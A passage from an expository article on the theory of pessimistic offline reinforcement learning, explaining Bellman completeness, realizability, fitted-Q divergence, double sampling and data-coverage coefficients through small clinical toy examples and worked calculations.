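# What provable guarantees for pessimistic offline reinforcement learning assume: well-specified function classes and data coverage

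## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why be pessimistic?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions, one after another, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of it is online, meaning the algorithm tries an action, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning (older papers call it "batch"), the algorithm receives a fixed set of records of past decisions and their outcomes, and must produce a decision rule from them without taking any new actions. The setting suits problems where experiments are expensive or put people at risk. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. The environment in these cases includes patients, customers or students, who are hard to simulate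 accurately.

The records may contain little or nothing about the actions that a new decision rule would take. Pessimistic algorithms therefore score each candidate rule by a lower bound on its value and choose the rule with the highest score. Theorems, most of them published since 2020, show that the chosen rule does nearly as well as any rule that the records cover adequately. These guarantees depend on assumptions about the records and the set of functions that the algorithm uses to estimate value.

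### The basic objects

In a made-up clinic, for example, a patient's blood pressure each day is High or Normal, and a doctor gives a full or half dose of medication. A full dose turns High into Normal by the next day, while a half dose leaves it High. Normal stays Normal on either dose. A Normal day earns reward 1, a High day earns 0, and every patient starts High.

- A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, a reward $R(s,a)$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for each next state, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The clinic is one, with $\gamma = 0.9$.
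- A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always give the full dose" is a policy, and $\pi$ stands for it in the rest of this list.
- The *return* $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$ is the expected discounted total reward. Here it is $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. A reward of 1 on every day would give $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, a number that plays the part of the horizon in discounted problems.
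- The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A half dose on the first day wastes that day, so $Q^\pi(\text{High}, \text{half}) = 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.
- The *Bellman operator* $T^\pi$ turns a guess $f$ at the Q-function into one step of reward plus the discounted guess at the next state: $(T^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s',a')]$, with $a'$ chosen by $\pi$. If $f$ is 10 everywhere, then $T^\pi f$ at (High, full) is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The difference $f - T^\pi f$, here 1, is the *Bellman error*. Only $Q^\pi$ has zero Bellman error everywhere.
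- The *occupancy* $d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair. It puts 0.1 on (High, full) and 0.9 on (Normal, full).
- The *dataset* holds $n$ tuples $(s,a,r,s')$, such as (High, half, 0, High). The pairs $(s,a)$ come independently from a data distribution $\mu$. Real records come as whole histories, in which neighbouring tuples depend on each other, so the independence is a simplification, though a standard one.

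### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Estimating the value of every option and choosing the highest tends to select an option whose value has been overestimated. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the problem to an inequality, $\mathbb{E}[\max_a X_a] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$, known as the optimizer's curse or maximization bias. Its example is a state with many available actions, each with a random reward of mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The largest of a handful of sampled rewards will still usually be positive, so an algorithm may wrongly rank this state above an alternative worth exactly 0.

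*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proved that learned values can exceed the true optimal ones even when the individual estimates are right on average. These errors spread over many steps because Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves each estimate towards the highest estimate at the next state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the result as a feedback loop in which overestimates spread to earlier state-action pairs.

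An online algorithm that overrates an action will take it, see a disappointing reward and correct its estimate. An offline algorithm can't make this correction because it collects no new data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe the problem as a spurious correlation between the chosen policy and the estimation error. If the policy were fixed before anyone saw the data, the errors of a sample average would cancel out in expectation. But a greedy policy is chosen using the same data that produced the errors, so it tends to favour actions whose values were overestimated by chance.

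The effect is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a decision process with one state and one decision, whose actions are called arms. In this illustrative example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and arms A, B and C have true means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around each observed mean with half-width $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, where $N$ is the number of samples from that arm and the interval misses the true mean with probability at most $\delta = 0.05$.

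| Arm | Samples | Observed mean | Half-width | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.457 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

The greedy rule picks C and loses 0.4 against A. The rule that maximises the lower bound picks A and loses nothing. (The 5% applies to each arm separately. Splitting it three ways, so that all the intervals hold together with probability 95%, widens the half-widths to about 0.049 and 1.09 and changes neither choice.)

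A single bad arm rarely gives two good draws, but among many bad arms, at least one probably will. If C gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, two samples would both be 1 only 4% of the time. With fifty such arms, each sampled twice, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 87%.

More data on the best arm does not help the greedy rule either. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proved that for every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit where over nine tenths of the data comes from the best arm and the greedy rule still loses a constant amount in expectation. In this bandit, the best arm always pays 1/2 and the others pay 1 a quarter of the time, so a single lucky draw from a rarely sampled arm is enough to make the greedy rule choose wrongly. On the same problem, the lower-bound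 rule's loss shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{(\log N)/N}$, where $N$ is now the size of the whole dataset.

### The two-line argument for pessimism

Write $R(a)$ for the true mean of arm $a$, $L(a)$ for its lower bound and $\hat a$ for the arm with the highest lower bound. Let $a$ be any arm that one would like to match, the comparator. Then, as Jiang and Xie show,

$$R(a) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a) - L(\hat a) \qquad \text{since } L(\hat a) \le R(\hat a),$$

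$$R(a) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a) - L(a) \qquad \text{since } \hat a \text{ maximises } L.$$

The right-hand side is how far the lower bound falls below the comparator's true value, which is at most twice the comparator's half-width. No other arm appears in it. In the illustration, the loss relative to A is guaranteed to be at most about 0.1, however badly sampled C is and however many arms like C there are (the intervals widen only logarithmically with the number of arms). The comparator need not be the best arm, so if the best arm has hardly any data, the same two lines still give a useful guarantee against the best of the well-sampled arms.

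The first line uses $L(\hat a) \le R(\hat a)$, and we don't know in advance which arm $\hat a$ will be, so the proof requires every interval to contain its arm's true value at once. Suppose a faulty formula gave C a half-width of 0.2. Its lower bound would then be 0.7, and the pessimistic rule would choose C despite the thousand samples of A. For a bandit, Hoeffding's inequality gives valid intervals assuming only that rewards are bounded and samples are independent. With many states and steps, the intervals also depend on a class of candidate value functions, and they can be wrong if that class is wrong.

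Pessimism can lose reward even when all the intervals are valid. If the true mean of C were 0.9, the lower-bound rule would still pick A and would lose 0.3. This wouldn't violate any theorem, because the bound on the loss relative to C is nearly 2, which is too large to be informative. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that for fixed sample counts, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all have the best possible worst-case loss, up to logarithmic factors. But they do well on different datasets. The lower-bound rule needs one good arm with many samples, while the optimistic rule, which picks the highest upper bound, needs many samples of every arm worse than some good one. If chance decides which of ten arms are well sampled, the pessimistic rule has the smaller loss bound at least 90% of the time. The case for pessimism therefore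 rests partly on the assumption that the data come from people who were already choosing reasonable actions fairly often.

### From one decision to many

With more than one step, an algorithm scores a policy through a candidate Q-function $f$ from a function class $F$. The estimated return is $J_f(\pi)$, the average of $f(s,a)$ over starting states and the policy's first action. An exact identity gives its error:

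$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a) - (T^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

The proof is a telescoping sum. The expectation under $d^\pi$ is $1-\gamma$ times the expected sum of $\gamma^t\big(f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$ over all times $t$. Each $f$ term after the first cancels with one from the previous time step, which leaves $f(s_0,a_0)$ minus the discounted rewards. In the clinic, the guess of 10 everywhere has Bellman error 1 at (High, full) and 0 at (Normal, full). The average error under $d^\pi$ is 0.1, and dividing it by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives 1, the gap between the guess of 10 and the true return of 9.

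The identity weights Bellman errors by how often the evaluated policy visits each state-action pair, but we can measure them only under the data distribution $\mu$. Suppose the clinic's doctors had only ever given High patients the half dose. For any number $x$, let $f(\text{High},\text{full}) = x$, $f(\text{High},\text{half}) = 0.9x$ and $f = 10$ on Normal days. This function has zero Bellman error on every recorded pair, and its estimate of the return is $x$. Even unlimited data of this kind therefore cannot determine the value of the full-dose policy, although the missing pair is only a tenth of that policy's occupancy. A data coverage assumption rules this out by bounding the ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$, whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$. The mean squared Bellman error under $d^\pi$ is then at most $C_\pi$ times the one under $\mu$.

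Coverage alone is not enough, because the algorithm can only choose among the functions in $F$. Suppose the records now cover all four state-action pairs equally and are unlimited in number, but $F$ contains only constant functions. No constant has zero Bellman error, and the one with the smallest mean squared Bellman error is 5. The estimated return is therefore 5 when the true return is 9, and more data will not change the estimate. (The constant 9 would give the right return, because its errors of +0.9 and −0.1 cancel under $d^\pi$. Xie and Jiang (2020) stated an earlier version of the identity in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They stress that such cancellation is possible and that methods based on squared errors do not take advantage of it.) Adding $Q^\pi$ to $F$ would correct the estimate in this example. In general, estimating the Bellman error from the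 data requires a further assumption, usually Bellman completeness, which says that $T^\pi$ never maps a function in $F$ to one outside it.

When the class is complete and the coverage finite, the identity turns into an error bound. Jiang and Xie derive, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

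where $\hat f$ is the function in $F$ with the smallest estimated Bellman error and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return.

### What "sample-efficient" means

Theorists call an algorithm sample-efficient if the number of samples it needs is polynomial in a few quantities. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list these as $1/\varepsilon$ for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the coverage coefficient and $\log|F|$, where $F$ is the function class. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, use the same standard. The list leaves out the number of states because that number can be enormous. A patient described by 100 yes-or-no measurements can be in about $10^{30}$ states, and no dataset will include more than a tiny fraction of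 them. By contrast, going from a million candidate functions to a trillion only doubles $\log|F|$. For infinite classes, other measures of capacity replace $\log|F|$, such as the dimension $d$ for linear functions of $d$ features.

Importance sampling estimates a policy's return by reweighting whole recorded histories. It needs no function class, but its weights multiply at every step, so the number of histories it requires is not always polynomial in the number of steps $H$. For example, if the recorded decisions were coin flips between two actions and the new policy is deterministic, that number grows like $2^H$, which is about $10^{15}$ for fifty steps. Methods based on value functions avoid this exponential growth but require assumptions about $F$.

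Polynomial can still mean a lot of data. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analysed fitted Q-iteration, a standard non-pessimistic algorithm, for a complete class and data that cover every policy. To come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $V_{\max}$ of the best return, it needs on the order of

$$n = \frac{C\,\log(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

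samples, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient for all policies. As an illustration, take $C = 10$, a million functions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula gives about 170 million tuples before any constant factor, and moving $\gamma$ to 0.99 multiplies that by ten thousand. Chen and Jiang proved a bound of the same order for a variant that minimises the Bellman error directly, and a year later Xie and Jiang removed two of that variant's four powers of the horizon, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is a hundredfold saving.

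## When is a function class well specified?

In supervised learning, a function class is well specified if it contains the function that best predicts the labels. This condition, called realizability, is enough because we can measure each candidate's error on fresh labelled examples and try a richer class if every candidate does badly. Value learning has no such labels, because $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return over the whole future and no single tuple $(s,a,r,s')$ contains it. An algorithm therefore has to build its regression targets partly from its own value estimates, and the function class $F$ may be unable to fit those targets even if it contains $Q^\pi$.

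### The ladder of conditions

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Realizability of $Q^*$ | $F$ contains the optimal policy's Q-function |
| All-policy realizability | $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy $\pi$ |
| Bellman completeness | $T^\pi f$ is in $F$ for every $f$ in $F$ and every candidate policy $\pi$ |
| Closure for all functions | $Tf$ is in $F$ for every function $f$ whatever, inside $F$ or not |
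| Model realizability | A known class of transition models contains the true one |

Here $T$, without a superscript, is the Bellman operator for optimal behaviour, which assumes the best next action: $(Tf)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} f(s',a')]$.

The table lists the conditions roughly from weak to strong, but they do not form a single chain. All-policy realizability implies realizability of $Q^*$ if the optimal policy is a candidate. Bellman completeness implies all-policy realizability if $F$ is finite. Applying $T^\pi$ repeatedly to any $f$ in $F$ produces functions that stay in $F$, and each function's largest distance from $Q^\pi$ is at most $\gamma$ times the previous one's. Because $F$ is finite, there are only finitely many possible distances, so one of them must be zero, and the function at that distance is $Q^\pi$.

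That argument needs closure at every state-action pair. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) measures violations of completeness only on average over the data distribution $\mu$. It therefore assumes realizability separately, because a small violation under $\mu$ does not bound errors where data are missing. Some papers define completeness with $T$ instead of $T^\pi$, which implies only realizability of $Q^*$. A class containing only $Q^*$ is complete in that sense, although it usually lacks the Q-functions of other policies.

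A small example shows that all-policy realizability does not imply completeness. A patient begins in a state called Start and is either Well or Ill the next day, with equal probability, after which the episode ends. The reward is 1 at Well and 0 at the other two states. Each state has a single action, so there is only one policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its Q-function $q$ is 0.45 at Start, 1 at Well and 0 at Ill. Let $g$ be 0.9 at Start and 1 at both Well and Ill. The class $\{q, g\}$ contains the Q-function of every policy, but it is not complete, because $h = T^\pi g$ is 0.9 at Start, 1 at Well and 0 at Ill, which is neither $q$ nor $g$. Adding $h$ makes the class complete, since $T^\pi h = q$.

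Closure for all functions is much stronger than completeness. Jiang and Xie show that if $F$ consists of all linear functions of a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, this closure holds only in a linear MDP, where rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in $\phi$. A 2019 paper by Yang and Wang claimed the same for ordinary completeness, but Zanette found an error in 2020. The counterexample is an environment with no rewards and arbitrarily complicated transitions, where $F$ is a linear class of functions that depend only on the action. $F$ is complete because $Tf$ is a constant for every $f$ in $F$, yet the transitions need not be linear in $\phi$. The distinction matters for pessimism that subtracts a penalty at every state-action pair, since the penalised function can fall outside $F$. The usual penalties are quadratic in the features, and *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear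 Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) points out that applying the Bellman operator to such functions can produce a function that is not linear in the features.

Papers don't use these names consistently. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses "Bellman completeness" for closure over all bounded value functions, not only those in $F$. A reader comparing two theorems that both assume completeness should check which functions the Bellman operator acts on.

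Model realizability concerns the transition probabilities and does not constrain a separately chosen class $F$. It relates to completeness because a learner who has the model class can use it to construct suitable value functions.

### Fitted-Q evaluation and how it diverges

Fitted-Q evaluation is the standard way to estimate $Q^\pi$ by regression. It works as follows.

1. Start with any function $f_0$ in $F$.
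2. In round $k$, compute a target $r + \gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ for each tuple, where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',a')$ over the policy's actions.
3. Let $f_k$ be the function in $F$ with the smallest mean squared distance to the targets.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The average target at $(s,a)$ is $(T^\pi f_{k-1})(s,a)$. With unlimited data, each round therefore returns the member of $F$ closest to $T^\pi f_{k-1}$ in mean square under $\mu$. If $F$ contains $T^\pi f_{k-1}$, the round applies the Bellman operator exactly and the largest error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$. Realizability ensures that $F$ contains $T^\pi f_{k-1}$ only when $f_{k-1}$ is $Q^\pi$. Since the guesses aren't known in advance, the usual analysis assumes Bellman completeness, which means that $F$ contains $T^\pi f$ for every $f \in F$.

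Without completeness, the estimates may never settle. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with two states and no decisions. State $x_1$ always moves to $x_2$, and $x_2$ stays where it is. Nothing ever pays or costs anything, so the true value is 0 in both states. The function class has one parameter $w$ and assigns value $w$ to $x_1$ and $2w$ to $x_2$. It is realizable, because $w = 0$ is exactly right. The next state is always $x_2$, so the target in both states is $2\gamma w_k$, and with equal weight on the two states the next parameter minimises

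$$(w - 2\gamma w_k)^2 + (2w - 2\gamma w_k)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w_{k+1} = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\, w_k.$$

If $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6, the parameter grows without limit from any nonzero starting value. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it grows by 8% a round, so a starting value of 1 passes 2,000 within 100 rounds. This happens because the targets are equal in the two states, while every function in the class except zero is twice as large in one state as in the other, and the least-squares compromise overshoots. Neither noise nor poor coverage causes the growth.

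van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest gap between two functions. Regression onto a linear class never increases the average squared gap under $\mu$. Neither property carries over to the other measure, so a round that combines the two steps can increase both.

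The data distribution determines which effect is stronger. To extend the example, let a share $p$ of the data come from $x_1$. The growth factor becomes $\gamma(4-2p)/(4-3p)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is above 1 exactly when $p$ is more than a third. A policy that starts in $x_1$ has only a tenth of its occupancy there, so data drawn from that occupancy have $p = 0.1$. The factor is then 0.92, and the iteration converges. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) studied temporal-difference learning, a relative of fitted-Q evaluation that updates after each observation. It proved that linear estimates converge when states come from the steady-state distribution of the process, though they can diverge when states are sampled without regard to the dynamics.

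Offline data seldom match the occupancy of the policy being evaluated, so van der Laan and Kallus multiply each tuple's squared error by the ratio of that policy's occupancy to the data distribution. For closed convex classes, with the true ratio and unlimited data, each round then shrinks distances by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ at their default setting. The limit is $Q^\pi$ if the class is realizable. Otherwise its error is at most $1/(1-\sqrt{\gamma})$ times that of the best function in the class, or about 19 times at $\gamma = 0.9$. This removes the need for completeness, but the learner has to estimate the occupancy ratio, which requires data that cover the policy and usually a second function class. Standard neural networks are not convex classes, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

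### The double-sampling problem

Divergence comes from the iteration. In the two-state example, Bellman residual minimisation would find $w = 0$ at once, because it minimises the squared Bellman error directly. It has a different problem when transitions are random.

The obvious estimate of the squared Bellman error is the mean of $(f(s,a) - y)^2$, where $y = r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$. Given $(s,a)$, the average of $y$ is $(T^\pi f)(s,a)$. Write $f - y$ as $(f - T^\pi f) + (T^\pi f - y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, and with rewards fixed by the state and action,

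$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f - T^\pi f)^2\big] \;+\; \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(f(s',\pi)\mid s,a\big)\big].$$

Ordinary regression also has a noise term, but it is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one has the smallest loss. The variance term above depends on $f$, so it penalises any function whose value varies between possible next states, even if the variation is real.

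Suppose the records in the Well and Ill illustration are unlimited, with 80% of tuples from Start and 10% from each of the other states.

| Function | Value at Start, Well, Ill | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Naive loss | Corrected loss using $\{q,g\}$ | Corrected loss using $\{q,g,h\}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $q$ (true) | 0.45, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0 | 0 |
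| $g$ | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $h$ | 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.324 | – | 0.162 |

The naive loss is smallest for $g$, which gives a return of 0.9 when the true return is 0.45. Its loss is lower because it wrongly assigns the same value to Well and Ill, so variance adds nothing to the loss.

Baird's 1995 remedy was to draw two independent next states from the same state and action and multiply the two errors. This "double sampling" gives an unbiased estimate, but it needs a simulator, because a fixed dataset from a large state space will rarely contain the same state twice.

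Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, studied learning from a single recorded trajectory, where nobody can draw a second next state. Their solution, as Jiang and Xie present it, is to estimate the variance term with a second regression and subtract it. Write $\mathcal{L}(f'; f)$ for the mean squared error of $f'$ as a predictor of the targets built from $f$. The best possible predictor is $T^\pi f$, and its remaining error is exactly the variance term. The corrected loss is

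$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) = \mathcal{L}(f; f) - \min_{f' \in F} \mathcal{L}(f'; f).$$

If $F$ contains $T^\pi f$, the minimum equals the variance term, and with unlimited data the corrected loss is the squared Bellman error. If $F$ lacks $T^\pi f$, the minimum is too large, which makes the corrected loss too small. In the table, the class $\{q, g\}$ contains no better predictor of $g$'s targets than $g$ itself, so $g$ has a corrected loss of 0 and ties with the true value function $q$. Adding $h$ makes the class complete, and then only $q$ has a loss of 0. Jiang and Xie point out that, in general, residual minimisation cannot distinguish $Q^\pi$ from even one other candidate without a further class that contains the missing predictors.

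Chen and Jiang allow the second regression to use a helper class $G$ separate from $F$, and require $G$ to contain $Tf$ for every $f$ in $F$. Enlarging $G$ then requires only more data, while enlarging $F$ adds to the functions $G$ must contain.

### Adding a function can break completeness

Realizability is monotone, because any larger class still contains $Q^\pi$. Adding functions can break completeness, however, because the class must then also contain the Bellman image of each new function. In the illustration, $\{q\}$ is complete, $\{q,g\}$ is not, and $\{q,g,h\}$ is complete again.

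Adding features to a linear class can likewise break or restore completeness. In the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example, a class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding the feature with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness and makes divergence possible. Adding another feature, equal to 1 in both states, restores completeness because the class then contains every function on the two states. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) describes this sensitivity to added features as a major drawback of assuming completeness for linear functions, and contrasts it with realizability of $Q^\pi$, which added features never break.

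Practitioners usually respond to a poor fit by using a larger neural network. The larger network will normally approximate $Q^\pi$ at least as well as the smaller one, but it may violate completeness more. The two networks are also hard to compare afterwards, because estimating their Bellman errors raises the double-sampling problem again.

Error bounds can include a term for violations of completeness, so completeness need not hold exactly. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) analyses repeated regression with a generative model, a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. Its bounds depend on the inherent Bellman residual, which is the largest distance, over all $f$ in $F$, between $Tf$ and the nearest member of $F$. The paper describes this residual as a measure of how well the function space is "aligned" with the dynamics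 and rewards. In the two-state example, the residual is infinite because the distance grows in proportion to $w$, and $w$ is unbounded.

These 2008 analyses came well before the theory of pessimism. In closely related settings, Chen and Jiang later improved the rate at which the statistical error falls from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times the data instead of sixteen. Their result covers finite classes, while the older ones also cover infinite classes.

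### How demanding is completeness?

Researchers disagree about how strong an assumption completeness is. The argument that it is mild starts with a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of transition models that includes the true one. Chen and Jiang let $F$ contain the optimal Q-function of each model, and let $G$ contain the result of applying each model's Bellman operator to each of those functions. The pair then satisfies realizability and completeness, and $\log|G|$ is at most twice $\log|\mathcal{M}|$. The number of samples needed has the same form as their bound for fitted Q-iteration, with $|\mathcal{M}|$ in place of $|F|$. For a single class and a fixed policy, Jiang and Xie start from any $F$ and repeatedly add the image of every member under every model's Bellman operator, for about as many rounds as the effective horizon. This yields an approximately complete class whose log-size is roughly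 the horizon times $\log|\mathcal{M}|$.

Realizability is enough for models because fitting one is supervised learning, with the observed next state as the label. But a model must predict the whole next state. For the patient with 100 yes-or-no measurements, it must give the joint probabilities of all 100 tomorrow, including those that are irrelevant to reward. Writing down a class that is sure to contain the true model therefore requires already knowing a lot about the environment.

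Linear MDPs provide another source of complete classes. If $P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s')$ and $R(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_R$, then for any function $f$,

$$(T^\pi f)(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_R + \gamma \sum_{s'} \psi(s')\, f(s',\pi)\Big),$$

which is linear in $\phi$ however irregular $f$ is. A related argument covers smooth environments. Because the Bellman operator averages $f$ over next states, $Tf$ is smooth whenever rewards and transition densities vary smoothly with the state and action, even if $f$ is jagged. A sufficiently rich class of smooth functions will then be nearly complete, although the violation may rise and fall as the class grows.

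The counterargument is that these constructions start from knowledge of the environment, while in practice people choose a network or features by hand. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that completeness can rarely be verified in advance for a given class and environment.

Completeness can be much stronger than realizability. Suppose $F$ contains every function that is constant within given groups of states. Chen and Jiang proved that $F$ is complete under $T$ if and only if the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that, for each action, states in the same group have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each group. Realizability of $Q^*$ requires only that states in the same group have equal optimal values for each action. Grouping patients by prognosis could satisfy realizability but not completeness if two patients with the same prognosis tend to move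 into different groups.

Grouped states also show that completeness is sometimes unnecessary. In the paper with the divergence example, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that value iteration on grouped states always converges when the model is known. The error is at most the largest spread of optimal values within a group, divided by $1-\gamma$. If optimal values are constant within groups, the error is zero, even when the grouping is not a bisimulation. These results depend on the special form of the class, because averaging within groups never increases the largest gap between two functions.

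### The Chen and Jiang conjecture

Divergence and double sampling are problems for particular algorithms, so a different algorithm might need only realizability and good coverage. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that this is impossible for algorithms that access a state only through its value profile, the list of numbers $f(s,a)$ for every $f$ in $F$ and every action $a$. Specifically, they conjectured that there is a family of decision processes, with the same states, actions and discount factor, for which no such algorithm is sample-efficient when $F$ consists of the family's optimal Q-functions and coverage is measured over all policies.

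The restriction to value profiles is meant to exclude model-based learning. Lower-bound proofs in statistics often use a family of exponentially many problems, but the logarithm of the family's size is still small. An algorithm that knew the family could use it as a model class, and the result on model classes would then guarantee efficient learning.

A counterexample must also have too many states for transitions to be estimated by counting. Chen and Jiang proved that if $F$ is realizable and the data adequately cover every state-action pair, an algorithm can learn from value profiles alone, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states and actions. The algorithm merges states that have identical profiles, which is safe because realizability gives them identical optimal values, and then estimates transitions by counting. In the Well and Ill illustration, the profiles under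 $\{q, g\}$ are all different, so counting would identify the true return even though the corrected loss cannot.

Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that realizability and coverage are not enough, even when $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy. Chen and Jiang had noted that an extra assumption other than completeness could also be sufficient, such as access to a second function class that contains the relevant state distributions.

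## What must the data cover?

The error bound for a complete class contains the concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$, the largest ratio of the policy's occupancy $d^\pi$ to the data distribution $\mu$. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same. In a bandit, a policy that always picks arm $a$ has $C_\pi = 1/\mu(a)$, so its coefficient is 20 if that arm has 5% of the data. The coefficient is infinite if the policy visits a state-action pair that never occurs in the data.

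Single-policy concentrability requires $C_\pi$ to be moderate only for the comparator policy, while all-policy concentrability requires it to be moderate for every candidate policy, which means $\max_\pi C_\pi$ must be moderate.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Suppose a non-pessimistic algorithm learns a function $f$ as an approximation to $Q^*$ and outputs the policy $\hat\pi$ that is greedy for $f$. Jiang and Xie bound its loss against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by

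$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[Tf - f] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[f - Tf]\Big).$$

The first expectation is small if the data cover the optimal policy. Keeping the second small requires the data to cover $\hat\pi$, which isn't known in advance because it depends on random errors in the data. The usual analysis therefore assumes that the data cover every policy that some $f$ in $F$ could produce. Pessimism removes this requirement. The second expectation divided by $1-\gamma$ equals $J_f(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$, the amount by which $f$ overestimates the value of the chosen policy, and this is zero or negative when $J_f(\hat\pi)$ is a valid lower bound on $J(\hat\pi)$.

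All-policy coverage can be impossible to achieve. Take a process with $H$ binary decisions in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so that the states form a tree with $2^H$ final state-action pairs. For each final pair, some deterministic policy always ends there. The probabilities of these pairs in the last-step data add up to 1, so at least one pair has probability $2^{-H}$ or less. For the policy that always ends at that pair, the ratio of its probability to the data's is at least $2^H$, or $|A|^H$ with $|A|$ actions. Evenly spread data achieves this minimum, which is about a billion for thirty binary decisions. Averaging occupancies over all $H$ steps reduces the figure by a factor of at most $H$. Jiang and Xie take this example from Chen and Jiang's 2019 paper.

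By contrast, if a process has one state and two actions, and the recorded actions were chosen by fair coin flips, $C_\pi$ is at most 2 for every policy at any horizon, because all action sequences pass through the same state. All-policy coverage is thus partly an assumption about the environment. In a low-rank decision process, which is a linear MDP whose $d$-dimensional features may be unknown, some data distribution always gives $\max_\pi C_\pi \le |A|d$. A mixture of $d$ well-chosen policies covers the states, and uniformly random actions add the factor $|A|$. However, a given dataset may not have been collected this way.

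Single-policy coverage is possible even in the tree. If ten policies each supply a tenth of the records, $C_\pi$ is at most 10 for each of them at any depth, and a pessimistic guarantee applies to the best of the ten. Under either kind of concentrability, the data can also contain states that no policy reaches. This is called over-coverage, and it matters for the lower bounds on realizability.

### Comparing errors instead of densities

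The proof of the error bound uses $C_\pi$ for one step only, which converts the mean squared Bellman error under $\mu$ into the one under $d^\pi$. The function class may contain no function whose error is concentrated where the density ratio is largest, and then $C_\pi$ is needlessly pessimistic. Jiang and Xie define two coefficients that compare the errors themselves:

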